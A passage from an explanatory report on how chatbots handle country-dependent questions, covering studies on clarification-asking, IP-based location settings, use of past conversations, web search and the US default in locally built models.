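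The benefit was smaller on short factual questions, which are more like the country-dependent question "When does the tax year end?" On the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, an older test built from Google searches, training raised how often Qwen asked for clarification from 1.1% to only 16.3%, and how often another model, Gemma 3 27B, did so from 1.1% to 34.4%. The main test was entirely in English, and its simulated user always cooperated, whereas a real person may ignore a question or give up.

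Models may not ask for clarification even when they can recognise that a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. One type of ambiguity they list is an unstated place, as in "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", which has different answers in the United States and Britain. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models caught 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many clear ones. When the models simply had to answer, even those that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

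Both studies suggest that training discourages models from asking questions by rewarding direct answers. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the success of training Qwen to ask, but neither study compared models trained with different rewards for answering directly.

*Generation Space Size* (2025) collected ten replies to each of 871 prompts, which gave each model ten chances per prompt to ask for clarification. Qwen3-8B asked at least once on 382 prompts (44%), and Llama-8B-Instruct on 124 (14%). These rates seem much higher, but if Qwen3-8B were equally likely to ask on every prompt, a rate of just 5.6% per reply would be enough to produce the 44%.

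### Location settings

A product can often estimate the country without asking the user. ChatGPT estimates location from the IP address, and it may turn a request for nearby restaurants into the search "top restaurants San Francisco". OpenAI says it may share the general location with search partners, but not the IP address itself. According to Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?*, Claude may use the IP address to estimate a user's city or region for features such as web search. Google lists the device's general area as one of Gemini's location sources.

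In the notice-period example, suppose the network address raises the probability that the country is Germany to 0.97. The expected loss from answering for Germany is then 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, which is less than the loss from asking a question.

Developers who build products on these models can supply a location with each search. OpenAI's *Web search* describes an optional setting for country, region, city and time zone, and Anthropic offers the same four fields. These settings tailor search results to a place. To tell the model which country's law applies, a developer can separately name the country in the model's standing instructions.

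Leaving the setting out can introduce a default country. In *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that GPT-5.5 couldn't identify the user's country until the developer made web search available. It then answered that the user was probably in the United States, even without searching. When the developer asked why, the model quoted an instruction that read "The user is in an estimated location of United States."

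Someone replied in the thread that this was expected and advised developers to set the location themselves. The first developer objected that some developers don't know where their users are, and found that sending the location setting without a country solved the problem. This is one person's undated report, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since. But it shows that an American default can come from the software around a model as well as from its training text. If GPT-5.4 received a similar instruction, that might help explain why Ceron and colleagues found more US bias in its replies when it could search, but it would not explain the larger increase they found for Claude.

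Even an accurate location helps only if the model uses it, and Claude and Meta AI did not use it in Hart's test of crisis helplines.

### Travellers, migrants and privacy

A network address shows roughly where a device connects to the internet, which may not be the country whose rules apply. Someone who lives in France and commutes to a job in Geneva needs the Swiss notice rule, even when they connect from home. A Canadian on a two-week trip to Spain probably still wants the Canadian rule. For a Chinese speaker who has moved to Berlin, the network address is a better clue than their language or an old Chengdu address saved in their account.

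OpenAI suggests that people who get results for the wrong area, perhaps because of a VPN, include their city, neighbourhood or postal code in the question. This helps someone who asked for a restaurant and got one in another city, but it is less useful to someone who asked about notice periods, because an answer for the wrong country may look normal. A chatbot that relies on location data should therefore still state the country it has assumed.

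Using location also reduces privacy, though a chatbot needs only the country to answer most questions about national law, and only the state or province to answer others. Users can stop Claude from using their location for features such as search, but Anthropic still infers their country or region to prevent abuse and to show the features available there. DuckDuckGo estimates a user's global region from their network address to set the preferred units, and doesn't save the address. Asking users for their country gives them more control than either approach, because the chatbot learns it only when a question depends on it, and they can decline to answer.

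### Clues from earlier conversations

A chatbot could also learn the country from the user's earlier conversations. In *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,936 requests, each paired with earlier conversations. The right reply depends on something about the user that the request leaves out, such as age, religion, health or country. One request asks for a reliable mobile phone company, and only an earlier conversation on an unrelated subject reveals where the user lives. The researchers adapted some of the location questions from Zhang and Choi's collection.

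Each model received the request alone, then with the one relevant conversation, then with the country stated outright. The table shows how often replies to location questions suited the user's country.

| Model | Request alone | With the relevant conversation | With the country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.3% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 11.2% | 82.6% | 99.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 79.5% | 100% |
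| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.6% | 73.3% | 99.3% |

When the prompt contained only the request, most replies assumed the United States or another Western country, and even the more general replies often used Western examples. Replies that suited no country in particular also failed, so subtracting the scores of 8% to 11% from 100% does not give the rate of wrong-country answers.

Scores near 100% mean that another model judged nearly all the replies to be written for the right country. The test didn't check whether the facts were correct, so a reply that recommended a defunct Nigerian phone company could still pass.

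Finding the relevant conversation was much harder than using it. Chatbots can't always reread everything a user has written, so many systems retrieve the past conversations that most resemble the new request. A conversation that mentions a Nigerian supermarket has little in common with a question about phone companies, so these systems can miss it. On the hardest questions, which covered location, age and religion, one standard system picked ten conversations from a history of 200 and found a relevant one 0.8% of the time. The best system found one 8% of the time. If only one conversation were relevant, picking ten at random would find it 5% of the time.

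These results are so low partly because Okite and colleagues deliberately chose relevant conversations that resembled the request as little as possible and surrounded them with others that resembled it closely. Ordinary conversation histories would usually be easier, and a user may mention their country in many conversations.

Giving a model the whole history didn't solve the problem either. With the user's messages from 50 conversations, GPT-5.4-mini's score across all types of request rose only from 47% to 51%, and Gemini's from 43% to 57%. Adding a few irrelevant conversations to the relevant one lowered Qwen's score from 74% to 60%.

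Saving the user's country as a short note would avoid the search, since the models almost always used a country that the researchers stated outright. ChatGPT can use saved memories this way when it rewrites a search query. The note would have to change when the user moves, and the user should be able to see and delete it.

### Web search

Su and Cardie's study also shows what search can and can't fix, though it gave the models Wikipedia passages supplied with each question, which is simpler than a live web search.

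| Average accuracy | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous questions | 54% | 67% |
| Ambiguous questions | 46% | 55% |

The passages raised accuracy on both kinds of question. Weaker models gained 15 to 30 points and the strongest only 2 to 8, as one would expect if the passages mainly filled gaps in what the models had learned. But the passages also made the models ask for clarification even less often, perhaps because a model treats a question as settled once it has a passage that answers one reading. The higher accuracy doesn't show that the models chose the reading a user had in mind, because the test didn't include users from particular countries.

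Search therefore mainly fixes knowledge gaps, as it did in Command's answers about national statistics. It doesn't reliably fix selection errors, since it reduced Gemini's US bias but not Claude's.

Search works better once the chatbot has decided which country the question is about, because the query can then include it. Otherwise the query may lose a clue in the question, such as its language. Another participant in the forum thread asked in Japanese for the latest news, and the model searched in English for "latest news". The results included British, Indian, Pakistani, Nigerian and Bangladeshi sites, and few Japanese ones.

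Developers can also restrict which websites a model searches. OpenAI's search tool accepts a list of up to 100 permitted websites, so a tenants' advice service in Scotland could limit it to Scottish official and legal sites. This would keep out American tenancy guides and supply local facts, but it suits only a service whose users all need the same country's rules. For a few critical facts, a company can supply the information directly, without using search or the model, as OpenAI does with its localised helplines.

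### Locally built models

A model trained on more text from a country should have fewer knowledge gaps about it, and the country it assumes by default may suit more of its users. Zhang, Fei and colleagues found that asking local questions in Chinese instead of English helped Chinese models more than others, which gives some support to the first idea. But their test compares two languages within each model, so it doesn't show that the Chinese models had learned more about China than GPT-5.4 had.

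In tests by Choi and colleagues, most locally built models detected far fewer of their own country's sensitivities than the leading international models did on average. Model size may explain part of this gap, because a small model that handles long requests badly may miss a taboo even if it was trained on a lot of local text.

Labelling training articles with their country, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, is a remedy for selection errors rather than knowledge gaps.

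Building a model outside the United States doesn't necessarily remove the American default either. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* found that when models were told to give a single answer to questions in English, the three Chinese models used American rules in 81% of their replies, compared with 70% for the four American models.
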